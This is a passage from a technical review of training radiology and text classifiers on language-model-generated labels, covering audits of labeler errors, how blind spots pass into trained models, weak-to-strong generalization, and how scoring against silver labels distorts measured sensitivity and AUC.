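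In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, Khan and Misri (2026) tested the effect of concentrated errors more directly. They used 2,818 examples written and labeled by a language model to train a second model that picks one of several options, such as the department that should handle a support ticket. They then changed some of the training labels and measured accuracy on 1,065 unchanged test items.

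| Changed training labels | Loss of accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 10%, at random | 0.2 |
| 20%, at random | 3.4 |
| 40%, at random | 8.7 |
| 20%, each to the option most easily confused with the right one | 7.4 |

Changing 20% of the labels to a confusable option lowered accuracy from 86.9% to about 79.5%, more than twice the drop from changing 20% at random. The model reached about the same accuracy when trained on only 564 correctly labeled examples, roughly a fifth of the training data.

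Each figure comes from a single training run, and the 10% result is compatible with a loss of up to 1.7 points. Khan and Misri also used the test items to find the confusable options, which may exaggerate the harm. They didn't test moving labels to a fixed but unrelated option, so it isn't clear how much of the harm came from concentrating the errors and how much from the options being easy to confuse.

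When a language model from another family relabeled the test items, it disagreed with the original labels on 3.5% of them. On questions with named options, it chose the confusable option in 16 of 33 disagreements. Real disagreements between language models therefore fall between random and concentrated errors. At an error rate of 3.5%, Khan and Misri estimate a loss of 0.1 points from random errors and 1.3 points from concentrated ones.

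The noise also lowered the model's confidence below its accuracy in every noisy run. The formula for *q* predicts this, since uniform errors pull every probability toward the middle.

### An audit of 565 radiology labels

*GreenRFM* describes an audit of radiology labels produced by Doubao, a language model from ByteDance. The reports came from Merlin, a Stanford collection of abdominal CT scans. The team first sorted 115,076 pairs of a finding and a sentence by context, such as negation, hedging, medical history or earlier surgery. A radiologist then labeled 565 of the pairs as present, absent or uncertain after reading up to three sentences from each report.

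| Radiologist | Doubao: uncertain or missing | Doubao: absent | Doubao: present | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain | 39 | 11 | 4 | 54 |
| Absent | 36 | 132 | 3 | 171 |
| Present | 82 | 25 | 233 | 340 |
| Total | 157 | 168 | 240 | 565 |

Doubao's output matched the radiologist's on 404 labels, or 71.5%. In 118 of the 161 disagreements, Doubao abstained, outputting "uncertain" where the radiologist gave a definite answer. Some of these abstentions occurred because the report only implied the finding. For example, when a report mentioned a renal cyst, the radiologist counted it as a dark area in the kidney, which is a separate label, while Doubao abstained.

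Doubao wrongly labeled a finding "present" in only two of 289 negated sentences. It did worse on the 96 hedged sentences, disagreeing with the radiologist on 35, but 21 of those disagreements were abstentions and only one was a false "present" label for an absent finding. Sentences about medical history had the highest agreement, at 82.4%.

*GreenRFM* calls the remaining errors predominantly conservative. This is fair for the "present" labels, since the radiologist agreed with 233 of 240. The "absent" labels were less reliable, because the radiologist considered the finding present in 25 of 168 (15%). These 25 enter the training data as wrong labels rather than abstentions.

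The reported sensitivity of 0.903 excludes abstentions. If they count as misses, Doubao identified 233 of 340 findings, or 69%. The sample also contained more "present" labels than "absent" ones, because the team took at most eight "present", six "absent" and six "uncertain" labels for each finding. In the labels for abdominal CT scans from the hospital in Anhui, "absent" outnumbers "present" by nearly four to one. At the audit's error rates, the same labeler's sensitivity on a dataset with four "absent" labels for each "present" one would be about 62%, again excluding abstentions.

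### What masking removes

*GreenRFM* masks the abstentions, leaving those labels out of the loss. This avoids training on guesses, but it can still bias the model if the masked cases differ from the rest.

In the audit, the radiologist gave a definite answer for 118 of Doubao's 157 abstentions, and 82 of these findings (69%) were present. Most findings on the list are absent in most patients, so masking the abstentions removes a disproportionate number of present findings. *GreenRFM* argues that confusion between "absent" and "uncertain" does little harm because the less common positive cases matter most for training, but most of the findings Doubao abstained on were present.

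This doesn't hold for every abstention. The audit sampled only reports with a sentence containing the name of the finding or a related keyword, so it left out findings that a report doesn't mention. Doubao also labels these −1, and they are usually absent.

Removing more positives than negatives does not necessarily harm the ranking. Suppose masking removes half the images with the finding, regardless of their appearance, and none of the images without it. This halves the odds of the finding for every image, so a true probability of 0.5 becomes 0.33, but the order of the images stays the same. A developer could correct for this by lowering the cutoff.

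Masking does more harm if the masked findings look different from the others. If Doubao abstains whenever a report mentions a "renal cyst", the network loses typical cysts as examples of dark areas in the kidney. It would then learn that label mainly from areas that radiologists describe in other ways, which may include more tumors. The audit shows that masking removes some kinds of findings more than others, but not whether the images differ, because nobody compared the masked scans with the unmasked ones.

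The team also compared masking with four other treatments of the −1 labels. The table lists the AUC, the specificity when the cutoff is low enough to catch 95% of true cases, and the calibration error (the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies).

| Treatment of −1 labels | AUC | Specificity at 95% sensitivity | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent, with a weight of 0.3 | 0.871 | 0.527 | 0.160 |
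| Middle step between absent and present | 0.866 | 0.516 | 0.172 |
| Masked | 0.863 | 0.513 | 0.155 |
| Third class | 0.862 | 0.522 | 0.166 |
| Target of 0.5 | 0.860 | 0.455 | 0.161 |

The AUCs are close, and their confidence intervals (about ±0.01) overlap. *GreenRFM* recommends the 0.3 weight as a promising option and reports better calibration for it. However, the 0.3 weight had a slightly higher calibration error than masking at this stage of training, and a lower one only after a later stage, in which the network also learned to match images with reports.

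The specificities differ more. With a target of 0.5, a model tuned to catch 95% of true cases would raise false alarms for 54.5% of patients without the finding, compared with 48.7% for masking. This is probably because most −1 labels stand for findings that the report doesn't mention. In the Anhui abdominal data, 59% of all labels are −1. Unmentioned findings are probably absent, so a target of 0.5 is much less accurate for them than a low one.

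### A newer model and six rules

The team then tried to reduce the errors, first by replacing Doubao with Claude Opus 4.7 and then by adding six rules to the prompt, based on mistakes the audit had found. Two of the rules require the label "present" for hedged findings and for chronic or stable ones. The others cover negation scope, the body's state after surgery, resolved findings, and unmentioned findings.

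| Labeler | Agreement with the radiologist | Kappa | F1, leaving out uncertain labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao | 71.5% | 0.546 | 0.943 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, same prompt | 78.0% | 0.654 | 0.982 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, six rules added | 91.7% | 0.844 | 0.985 |

The newer model brought most of the improvement in F1, while the rules mainly specified when it should give a definite answer. The measured gain from the rules is probably too high, because the team tested them on the same 565 cases it had used to write them. A fair test would need reports that were not used to write the rules.

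The rules also increased the labels' agreement with one radiologist, who read excerpts but not the scans. Relabeling hedged findings as "present" improves that agreement but may make the labels less accurate for hedges like "cannot be excluded". The team did not train an image model on the new labels, so the audit can't show whether better agreement produces a better model.

### Training with deliberately wrong labels

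*GreenRFM* tested how much label noise its image model could tolerate by flipping some of the definite labels at random and leaving the −1 labels masked. The AUC fell from 0.856 without flips to 0.795 with 20% of the labels flipped and 0.529 with 40% flipped, which is barely better than guessing.

This last result is compatible with the theory. When *a* + *b* is below 1, as it is here with both at 0.4, the theory guarantees a correct ranking only with unlimited data. Merlin has 25,528 scans, and about a fifth of them are reserved for testing.

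Random label errors leave a weaker pattern to learn when a finding is rare. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 patients have a finding and that 40% of all labels are flipped. Then 12 of the 20 real cases are still labeled "present", but so are 392 of the 980 patients without the finding. Only 3.0% of the patients labeled "present" have the finding, compared with 1.3% of those labeled "absent". With 20% of labels flipped, the difference would be much clearer, at 7.5% and 0.5%. A large network can also memorize individual wrong labels instead of learning the weak pattern.

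The rest of the experiment supports the theory. Flipping 80% of the labels is the same as flipping 20% and then swapping "present" and "absent". The formula therefore predicts that the network learns as well as it does with 20% flipped but ranks the images in reverse, so 1 minus its AUC should be about the same as the AUC with 20% flipped.

| Labels flipped | AUC | Labels flipped | AUC | 1 − AUC |
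|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.856 | 100% | 0.135 | 0.865 |
| 20% | 0.795 | 80% | 0.201 | 0.799 |
| 40% | 0.529 | 60% | 0.416 | 0.584 |

The first two pairs match almost perfectly. The last pair should match too, but it differs by 0.055, which suggests that results vary considerably between training runs when the labels contain so little information. The 0.529 is therefore uncertain, although either figure would mean the network had learned very little. Training on a larger dataset, again with 40% of the labels flipped, would show whether the shortage of data was the cause.

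Random flips did less harm in Khan and Misri's experiment, where flipping 40% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 8.7 points. Their questions had up to 12 options, so random errors were often spread over many wrong answers, while a yes-or-no label can only flip to its opposite. Their model also answered 69% of the questions correctly before any training on these labels.

In other tests, *GreenRFM* kept the definite labels and changed only the −1 labels. The AUC was 0.828 when all of them became "absent", 0.785 when all became "present" and 0.770 when each became one or the other at random. "Absent" probably did best because most unmentioned findings are absent. Changing a fifth of the −1 labels to "present" lowered the AUC to 0.780. If −1 labels are as common in Merlin as in the Anhui data, that fifth would outnumber the original "present" labels.

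*GreenRFM* concludes that its model tolerates realistic, uncertainty-like noise better than arbitrary flips. The results support this for labels that the labeler marked as uncertain, but they don't cover the 25 findings in the audit that Doubao labeled "absent" without marking them as uncertain. Those errors are neither random flips nor abstentions, and *GreenRFM* doesn't test errors like them.

### Silver labels against curated ones

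*GreenRFM* reports that an image model trained on Doubao's labels did slightly better than one trained on Merlin's official labels, with an AUC of 0.874 compared with 0.858. *GreenRFM* describes the official labels as curated and verified by people. If the result is sound, Doubao's errors did not measurably harm the image model.

Whether the comparison is sound depends on the labels used for scoring. *GreenRFM* states that the models were compared on the Merlin test set, but not whether Doubao's labels or the official ones counted as correct. If the official labels were used, the model trained on Doubao's labels scored higher despite a disadvantage. If Doubao's labels were used, that model had an advantage, because it would be marked correct when it repeated Doubao's mistakes.

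The choice could matter a great deal, because one set of labels often gives a definite answer where the other does not. Where both give a definite label, they agree almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.94. When "uncertain" counts as a separate category, kappa is only 0.10. If every uncertain label becomes "absent", Doubao's labels have a recall of 0.97 against the official ones but a precision of only 0.33. Most of the extra positives must therefore be findings for which the official label is "uncertain or missing". An AUC requires a yes or no for every case, so someone also had to drop or convert the uncertain test labels, and *GreenRFM* doesn't explain how.

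The extra positives may also explain the result. Both models were trained without the uncertain labels, so the one trained on Doubao's labels had more positive examples. It could have performed better because it had more labels, even if some of them were less accurate.

The silver labels' advantage of 0.016 is also slightly smaller than the variation between experiments. Training on Merlin with uncertain labels masked gave an AUC of 0.874 in this comparison, 0.863 in the test of the five treatments and 0.856 in the test with flipped labels, a range of 0.018. *GreenRFM* doesn't explain why these results differ.

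## How a labeler's blind spots enter the trained model

A labeler has a blind spot when it errs consistently on an identifiable kind of case, such as hearts that the radiologist calls "mildly enlarged". A downstream model may learn the error from the labels and repeat it on new patients. The argument that it will do so has four premises:

1. The labeler makes the same mistake on most cases of some kind.
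2. The downstream model's input shows which cases are of that kind.
3. The model is able to learn the pattern.
4. Nothing in training contradicts the wrong labels.

If all of this is true, training pushes the model to make the labeler's mistake, because that is how it best matches its training labels. Any of the premises can fail in practice. The most serious doubts are whether an image reveals anything about the wording of its report and whether a capable model copies its labeler.

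### One abbreviation, two hospitals

Suppose two hospitals each supply half of the chest X-rays in a training set, and pneumothorax is equally common at both. Radiologists at hospital A write "PTX", which the labeler misses 80% of the time, labeling the finding "absent". Radiologists at hospital B write the word out, and the labeler always gets it right. The labeler never reports a pneumothorax that isn't there.

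Now take a group of similar-looking X-rays with a true probability of pneumothorax of 0.9. Without false positives, the formula for the learned probability reduces to (1 − *b*)*p*, where *b* is the miss rate:

- Hospital A: 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18
- Hospital B: 1.0 × 0.9 = 0.90

A network that can distinguish the hospitals learns both numbers. If two patients' lungs look the same, at a cutoff of 0.5 it predicts "absent" for the patient at hospital A and "present" for the patient at hospital B.

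If the same number of misses were spread evenly over both hospitals, the miss rate would be 40% at each. A true probability of 0.9 would then be learned as 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, which is still "present", but a true probability of 0.8 would become 0.48, or "absent". When all the misses are at hospital A, even a pneumothorax that is certain to be present there gets a learned probability of only 0.20.

More data doesn't help hospital A. It just gives the network a more precise estimate of 0.18.

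A network that can't distinguish the hospitals averages over them and learns 0.54 for both, as if the misses had been spread evenly. Many real networks would partly distinguish them. If an image has probability *r* of coming from hospital A, given what the network can detect in it, the learned value is 0.9 × (1 − 0.8*r*). This falls below 0.5 once *r* exceeds 0.56, so even a weak clue to the hospital can change the prediction.

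### Whether labelers err consistently

Language models tend to repeat their mistakes. GPT-4o-mini, for example, kept mislabeling the same research papers when Kim and colleagues ran it ten times. In *Knowledge Distillation in Automated Annotation*, Pangakis and Wolken (2024) had GPT-4 look for references to immigration in American political speeches, and at first it counted any speech that mentioned a foreign country or a foreign national as referring to immigration.

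A developer can find and fix some of a labeler's blind spots before training, so those that remain in the training labels are likely to be the rare ones. Pangakis and Wolken compared GPT-4's labels with human ones on 250 texts for each task, read the disagreements (usually about 50) and clarified the prompt. This works well for common blind spots, but a kind of case that makes up 1% of the texts will appear only two or three times on average in a random sample of 250, and has an 8% chance of not appearing at all.

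### What an image reveals about its report

The main objection to the argument is that an image model is not given the wording of the reports. If radiologists at both hospitals used "PTX" and "pneumothorax" interchangeably, the labeler's errors would act like random noise.

Several studies of bone X-rays and spine scans support this objection. Al Mohamad, Donle and colleagues (2025) had Mixtral-8×7B, a freely downloadable language model, read German reports on ankle X-rays from a Berlin hospital and decide whether there was a fracture. They tried 31 prompts, according to the trade-press summary *Automated Labelling of Radiology Reports with LLMs*, and the best was 92% accurate on a test set of 250 reports, or about 20 mistakes. The team then used Mixtral's labels to train an image network on 15,896 X-rays. The network was 89.5% accurate, with an AUC of 0.926, which they consider comparable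 to models trained on manual labels.

*Enhancing Wrist Fracture Detection through LLM-Powered Data Extraction and Knowledge-Based Ensemble Learning* tuned an existing model on labels extracted from the reports of almost 3,000 X-rays of children's wrists. Validation and testing used 300 expert-annotated images. The model's detection score for fractures rose from 76% to 83%, about the same as for models tuned on expert annotations. *Automated Spinal MRI Labelling from Reports Using a Large Language Model* (2024) also found that classifiers trained on extracted labels performed similarly to those trained on expert-annotated scans.

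These results are good evidence that report-reading errors don't ruin an image model. They are much weaker evidence that no blind spot gets through, because a blind spot can be too small to affect an average. Suppose that Mixtral had consistently missed one type of ankle fracture that makes up 5% of all fractures, and that the network therefore ranked those fractures no better than chance. If its AUC on the other fractures was 0.948, its overall AUC would be

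0.95 × 0.948 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.926

which is the figure the team reported. The ankle study also drew its images from one hospital and asked a single yes-or-no question, so it had few opportunities to pick up a blind spot tied to a particular hospital's wording.

Wording can be related to the image, as with the "mildly enlarged" hearts. Hospitals use different machines and place different markers on their films, so an image may show which hospital it came from. Radiologists may also write in shorthand about patients in intensive care, whose X-rays show tubes and wires. The objection therefore holds when wording varies by accident, but not when it depends on the hospital, the patient or the severity of the finding.

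### Students that outperform their labelers

The argument also assumes that the model can and will learn the labeler's errors. But a model trained on imperfect labels (the student) sometimes becomes more accurate than the labeler (the teacher). The best-known demonstration is *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), in which OpenAI researchers used small models as a stand-in for humans supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. They trained a GPT-4 model on labels from a GPT-2-level model. On language tasks, the student typically closed about half the gap between its teacher and a GPT-4 model trained on correct labels. It closed nearly 80% when the researchers changed the loss function to encourage confident predictions, even ones that contradicted the labels.

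The students agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right, so they must still have copied some of the errors. Larger students copied fewer. When the student was much stronger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it learned the teacher's errors. Stopping training at the best moment would have closed another 15 percentage points of the gap on the language tasks, but finding that moment requires correct labels.

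The experiments by Burns and colleagues that are most useful for understanding blind spots kept the error rate the same and changed which labels were wrong. In one, the teacher was a simple model that used some of the student's own input features, so the student could reproduce every mistake. The student hardly improved on its teacher. When they flipped the same share of labels at random, the student became substantially more accurate than its labels. In another, they flipped the labels of the longest texts, and students learned these errors much faster than the errors of a real weak model.

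In another test, adding the teacher's answer to the end of every question made the teacher's mistakes trivial to copy. The students then closed only 0.2% of the gap on average, compared with about 20% on the original tasks. Even with the modified loss function, they closed less than 5%, compared with about 80% on the original tasks. The students' advantage thus depended on the errors being hard to predict from the input.

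Later work offers several explanations for why students do better than their teachers. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists three from the literature: the student can represent more than the teacher, its training penalizes complicated solutions more heavily, or its training stops before it fully learns the teacher's errors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) considers complementary knowledge. A student with 60% accuracy and a teacher with 70% can produce a model with 75% if each correctly answers some cases the other gets wrong.

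Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give an exact formula for a simple class of students, those that can learn only combinations of a fixed set of features. They measure error as the average squared difference from the truth, and divide the teacher's error into a part the student can represent and a part it can't:

teacher's error = representable part + unrepresentable part

student's error = *A* + representable part

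*A* is the error the student would have even with correct labels. The student therefore beats its teacher exactly when the unrepresentable part is larger than *A*. Suppose *A* is 2 and the teacher's error stays at 5. The student's error is 3 if the representable part is 1, but 6 if the representable part is 4.

In the two-hospital example, an image model has no feature for whether the report uses "PTX", so it filters out the part of the error that depends only on the spelling. If it has a feature for whether an X-ray looks like one from hospital A, it learns the part that depends on the hospital. The formula applies to a network if only the last layer is trained, on fixed features, but not if all layers are trained.

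Where both models read the same text, students often improve on their labelers but still fall well short of what correct labels would give. In radiology, *Enhancing Disease Detection in Radiology Reports Through Fine-tuning Lightweight LLM* (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B on the noisy labels of MIMIC-CXR, a public chest X-ray dataset. Scored against more carefully made labels, the student had an F1 of 0.67, compared with 0.63 for the labels it had learned from. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Candidates, then Distill*, compared several ways of training a small text model on the output of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. The table gives accuracy on the test sets:

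| Task | GPT-3.5 with examples | Student, one label per text | Student, several candidates | Student, correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Types of question | 77.2% | 81.0% | 87.8% | 97.8% |
| Sentences from trial abstracts | 65.9% | 67.7% | 70.6% | 84.5% |
| Banking queries | 68.9% | 72.4% | 76.0% | 93.3% |
| News topics | 88.1% | 88.3% | 88.8% | 92.3% |
| Medical abstracts | 63.4% | 63.5% | 64.2% | 64.5% |
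| Encyclopedia topics | 95.4% | 97.6% | 98.7% | 98.8% |

The student beat GPT-3.5 on every task when each text had one label. But in classifying questions by type, it closed only 18% of the gap between GPT-3.5 and a student trained on correct labels, and on trial abstracts only 10%.

For the "several candidates" column, GPT-3.5 listed every label it rated as possible. The student started with equal weight on each candidate and, as training went on, shifted weight toward those to which it assigned the highest probability. This helps because the list contains the right label more often than GPT-3.5's single answer is right. It can't help much when a blind spot keeps the right label off the list, because a labeler that overlooks "PTX" has no basis for listing "present".

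### What can contradict a wrong label

Correct labels on similar cases are the most obvious evidence against wrong ones. At hospital A, the labeler gets a fifth of the pneumothoraces right, but the wrong labels outnumber the right ones four to one. Correct labels from hospital B would help if the network couldn't tell the hospitals apart or if a constraint forced it to treat them alike.

A model can also draw on knowledge from earlier training. GPT-4 had been trained on an enormous amount of text before Burns and colleagues trained it on weak labels, so it may already have been able to answer many of the questions. An image network pretrained on everyday photographs has no comparable knowledge of pneumothorax, so the silver labels may be its only source of information about the condition. Results from large language models may therefore overstate how well image models can learn from weak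 labels, although image models have the advantage of not seeing the text.

More unlabeled cases can't show whether a student model has corrected its labeler's errors or made them worse. Li and Cai construct an example in which the same inputs, labels and student are compatible with two different truths. The student's squared error is 3 lower than its teacher's under one and 1 higher under the other. A developer who has only silver labels, however many, can't tell which is the case. The developer also needs some correct labels or other outside knowledge.

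### Silver labels on four text datasets

Lu and Smith (2025), in *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*, compared silver labels with correct ones. They trained RoBERTa, a small text model, on up to 5,000 texts from each of four datasets. The labels came either from the dataset itself or from one of two versions of Alibaba's language model Qwen2.5, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. Each Qwen2.5 prompt included three worked examples, and they trained each RoBERTa model five times.

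The table gives average accuracy and then macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class. Macro F1 weights rare and common classes equally, so it drops when a model fails on rare classes.

| Task | Correct labels | 3B labels | 7B labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews: positive or negative | 93.8 / 93.8 | 93.3 / 93.3 | 93.0 / 92.9 |
| Products: four categories | 96.3 / 96.2 | 66.1 / 66.6 | 92.7 / 92.9 |
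| Party manifestos: past, present or future | 83.6 / 79.4 | 66.0 / 41.9 | 71.5 / 60.6 |
| Tweets: hateful, offensive or neither | 91.1 / 75.2 | 86.9 / 65.2 | 83.9 / 56.5 |

Training on silver labels barely hurt performance on film reviews, where the classes are balanced and the task is easy. On manifestos and tweets, where some classes are rare, macro F1 fell much further than accuracy. With the larger labeler, accuracy on tweets dropped by 7 points and macro F1 by 19. Lu and Smith examined the errors and found that both the labelers and the models trained on their labels did worse on the minority classes.

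The predictions also varied more between training runs. When the model was trained on correct labels, 82% of its predictions on manifestos were the same in all five runs, compared with 50% for the smaller labeler's labels and 30% for the larger one's. This variation is a different problem from a blind spot, which would tend to produce the same mistake in every run. It suggests that the labels for many texts were too inconsistent for the model to learn a stable prediction.

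Models trained on silver labels stopped improving sooner as the training set grew. Lu and Smith explain these plateaus by dividing the expected error into two terms:

expected error ≈ KL(truth ‖ labels) + average KL(labels ‖ model)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are identical. More data can shrink the second term but not the first. For the X-rays at hospital A, the truth is 0.9 and the labels give 0.18, so the first term is

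0.9 log(0.9 / 0.18) + 0.1 log(0.1 / 0.82) = 1.24

If the misses were spread over both hospitals, it would be 0.31.

The formula assumes that the trained models match the labels on average, which isn't true of students that correct some of their teacher's consistent mistakes. It also describes probabilities, so it doesn't always predict a plateau in accuracy. For example, uniform noise also makes the first term positive, but a model with enough data can still give the right yes-or-no answers.

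Lu and Smith tried two ways of replacing the larger labeler's doubtful silver labels with correct ones. The first ranks the labels by the labeler's uncertainty (the entropy of its predicted probabilities) and replaces the most uncertain 5% or 25%. This helped little. Macro F1 rose from 60.6 to 62.5 on manifestos and from 56.5 to 61.4 on tweets, but accuracy fell slightly on both. Uncertainty is a poor guide to blind spots because a labeler can be confident in a wrong label.

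The other remedy runs the labeler several times with different worked examples in the prompt and replaces the labels that change. It raised macro F1 to 78.0 on manifestos and 74.1 on tweets, within about a point of the results with correct labels. On manifestos, the share of stable predictions also returned to 82%. These results are better than the paper's introduction suggests, since it reports a recovery of only 60–75% of the gap and doesn't describe either remedy as stabilizing training.

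The success of the second remedy is some evidence that blind spots are not the main cause of the losses on these datasets. A labeler with a firm blind spot would make the same mistake whatever examples the prompt contained, so the remedy would not correct it. However, Lu and Smith don't report how many labels they replaced. If they replaced many, much of the gain may come from training on more correct labels.

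Both labelers in the experiments are very small by current standards, and the paper acknowledges that better ones could make the problem less relevant. None of the texts are experts' working records. The study also doesn't compare the labelers' errors with random errors at the same rate, so it can't show how much of the loss came from the pattern of the errors and how much from their number.

### Fourteen social science tasks

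Pangakis and Wolken reach a more favorable conclusion. They repeated 14 text classification tasks from published social science research, using datasets from password-protected archives so that GPT-4 was unlikely to have seen the human labels. For each task, they trained small text models on 1,000 GPT-4 labels or on human labels and tested them on 1,000 other texts that humans had labeled. The table gives the median over the 14 tasks for one of the models, BERT:

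| | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 itself | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| BERT, 1,000 GPT-4 labels | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| BERT, 1,000 human labels | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| BERT, 250 human labels | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.30 |

Pangakis and Wolken report a median F1 gap of 0.039 between GPT-4 labels and human labels and call the performance comparable. A researcher who can afford only 250 human labels is better off with 1,000 GPT-4 labels.

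Precision and recall show a different pattern from F1. GPT-4 often assigned a category to texts that didn't belong in it. BERT's median precision was 0.71 when trained on human labels and 0.50 when trained on GPT-4's, almost the same as GPT-4's own 0.51. BERT therefore inherited the overall direction of GPT-4's errors, but a general tendency to assign categories too often could produce these medians without any blind spot. Pangakis and Wolken warn that a model trained on GPT-4 labels could make correlated errors that nobody notices, and they expect such training to magnify biases in the labels instead of offsetting them.

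The contrast with Lu and Smith is partly because GPT-4 was a much stronger labeler than either version of Qwen, and the researchers had checked its prompt against human labels. But the results differ less than the conclusions suggest. RoBERTa, the model that Lu and Smith used, had a median F1 of 0.55 on the social science tasks when trained on human labels and 0.42 when trained on GPT-4 labels.

### Hospitals, languages and patient groups

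A blind spot does the most harm when all of its errors fall on the same group of patients. Such blind spots may appear as differences in accuracy between hospitals or languages. In Kreutzer and colleagues' study, the share of reports that GPT-4o got fully correct varied with the hospital and body part. In *Prompt engineering enables open-source large language models to match proprietary models*, Petersen, Beck and colleagues tested eight language models on Danish reports from three emergency hospitals. They used 600 reports to develop the prompts and 2,339 to evaluate the models.

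These studies measure how well labelers read reports from particular places, but neither tests whether differences in labeling errors between hospitals or languages carry over to a trained model. To test this, a team would have to measure the labeler's errors at each hospital, train one image model on the silver labels and another on expert labels, and check whether the first model does worse at the hospitals where the labeler did worse.

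The closest evidence comes from ordinary photographs. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, studied teachers and students trained on data in which one group is rare, such as pictures of waterbirds on land. They note that patient group or imaging device can skew medical labels in a similar way. Their theory predicts that a student with enough labels always outperforms its teacher if the minority group has the same share in both models' training data, but can do worse, however many labels it gets, if the shares differ.

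For example, suppose that the minority makes up 40% of the teacher's training data, 10% of the student's and 50% of the test data. In the simplest version of the theory, where the two models represent the groups in unrelated ways, their errors are proportional to:

- Teacher: *k* + (0.5 − 0.4)² *M* = *k* + 0.01*M*
- Student: 1 + (0.1 − 0.4)² *M* = 1 + 0.09*M*

*M* measures how different the groups look to the teacher. *k* is at least 2 and grows with the number of group-related features the teacher uses. With *k* = 2 and *M* = 20, the teacher's error is 2.2 and the student's is 2.8. If the student's data also had a 40% minority, its error would be 1.

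In experiments on four image datasets, the student's advantage also shrank as the minority group's shares of the teacher's and student's data moved apart, including when the student's data became more balanced. When a teacher had learned from few or no minority images, students gained less from a balanced training set than from one as unbalanced as the teacher's. Balancing the images therefore isn't a safe remedy if the labeler of the added images handles the minority group badly.

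The parallel with medical records is loose, because Liu and colleagues' teacher models are given the same images as their students, while a language model is given a report. But a developer who tunes a prompt on reports from one hospital and then labels reports from ten others creates a similar mismatch. Liu and colleagues also cite five studies in which training a small model on a larger one's output harmed its performance on minority groups. A good average score for a model trained on silver labels therefore doesn't guarantee that it works equally well for every group of patients.

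## Testing a model against labels from the same source

The easiest way to test a model trained on silver labels is to hold back some cases and score the model against their silver labels. The labeler's mistakes then distort the score. They lower it when the model gets a case right that the labeler got wrong, since this counts as an error, and they raise it when the model repeats the labeler's mistake, since this counts as correct.

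### A perfect model with a poor score

Suppose a test set has one X-ray from each of 10,000 patients, 1,000 of whom have pneumonia, and the labeler has 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity. The labeler marks 900 of the patients with pneumonia "present", along with 180 of the 9,000 without it, for a total of 1,080. A perfect model flags exactly the 1,000 real cases, but only 900 of those are labeled "present". Its observed sensitivity is therefore 900/1,080, or 83.3%.

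With prevalence *π*, labeler sensitivity *Se* and labeler specificity *Sp*, the same calculation for a perfect model is

observed sensitivity = *π* × *Se* / (*π* × *Se* + (1 − *π*)(1 − *Sp*))

This is the labeler's precision, so it falls quickly as a finding becomes rarer. The table shows a perfect model's observed sensitivity when the labeler never misses a real case:

| Prevalence | Labeler specificity 99% | 95% | 90% |
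|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35% | 26% | 7% | 3% |
| 2.61% | 73% | 35% | 21% |
| 10% | 92% | 69% | 53% |
| 50% | 99% | 95% | 91% |

The two lowest prevalences occur in real data. *Data Scaling Laws for Radiology Foundation Models* (2025) tested image models on 14 findings with prevalences from 0.35% to 14.34%, ten of them below 3%.

The labeler's sensitivity matters much less for rare findings. At 10% prevalence and 95% labeler specificity, lowering the labeler's sensitivity from 100% to 90% reduces a perfect model's observed sensitivity only from 69% to 67%. For very common findings, label errors mainly distort the model's observed specificity. At 90% prevalence, a labeler that misses 5% of real cases and raises no false alarms gives a perfect model an observed specificity of 69%.

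Chavoshi and colleagues (preprint 2025, journal version 2026) simulated this effect with 10,000 artificial cases at prevalences from 10% to 90%. They varied the sensitivity and specificity of both the labeler and the diagnostic model between 90% and 100%, and ran 5,000 random trials for each combination. The models usually scored below their true performance. Chavoshi and colleagues therefore recommend prompts that favor specificity when a finding is rare and sensitivity when it is common.

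The preprint's abstract has an error in its main example. It reports that a perfect model would have an observed sensitivity of about 53% at 10% prevalence and 95% labeler specificity, but the formula gives 69%. The 53% figure is correct for 90% specificity, as the preprint's results section reports.

The simulation also assumes that the model's errors are independent of the labeler's, and the direction of the bias depends on this assumption. If the errors are independent, the cases labeled "present" are a mixture of real cases, which the model flags at its true sensitivity, and healthy patients, whom it flags at its false-alarm rate. The observed sensitivity is an average of these two rates, so it is below the true sensitivity for any model that does better than guessing. Chavoshi and colleagues acknowledge that the errors may be related in real clinical settings.

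AUC shrinks in a similar way. It comes from comparing a case labeled "present" with a case labeled "absent". If both labels are right, the model ranks the pair correctly with a probability equal to its true AUC, *A*. If both are wrong, the probability is 1 − *A*. If only one is wrong, the two cases have the same true status and the probability is 0.5. Adding these up gives

observed AUC = 0.5 + (*v* + *w* − 1)(*A* − 0.5)

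where *v* is the share of "present" labels that are right and *w* is the share of "absent" labels that are right. In the pneumonia example, these are 0.833 and 0.989, so a perfect model has an observed AUC of 0.91, and a model with a true AUC of 0.90 has one of 0.83. For a finding with a prevalence of 0.35% and a labeler with 99% specificity and no misses, even a perfect model would reach only 0.63.

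*Label Accuracy in Electronic Health Records* found a comparable effect in real data, though its labels came from diagnoses in hospital records, not from a language model. It compared recorded diagnoses of diabetes in pregnancy with validated ones for 37,651 pregnancies. The records missed 564 of 3,952 real cases and wrongly listed 771 others, giving a sensitivity of 86% and a specificity of 98%. By the formula, a perfect model tested on these records would have an observed sensitivity of 81%.

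Correcting the training labels made almost no difference to the study's prediction model, but correcting the test labels raised its average precision, which measures how well a model places real cases at the top of its ranking. A developer who saw only the uncorrected score would have underestimated the model.

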